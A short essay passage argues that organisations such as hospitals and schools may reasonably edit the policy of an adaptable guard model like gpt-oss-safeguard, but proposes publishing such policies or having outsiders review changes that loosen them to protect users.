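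Owners have a stronger case for editing a guard model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released for others to adapt. A hospital may need a policy that allows frank questions about overdoses, while a school may need a stricter one, and neither should need OpenAI's approval for each change. But the people who chat with these systems depend on the policy as the resident depends on the robot's limit, and they can't see it either. Publishing the policy, or at least having someone outside the organisation review changes that loosen it, would protect them and still let the hospital or school edit it.
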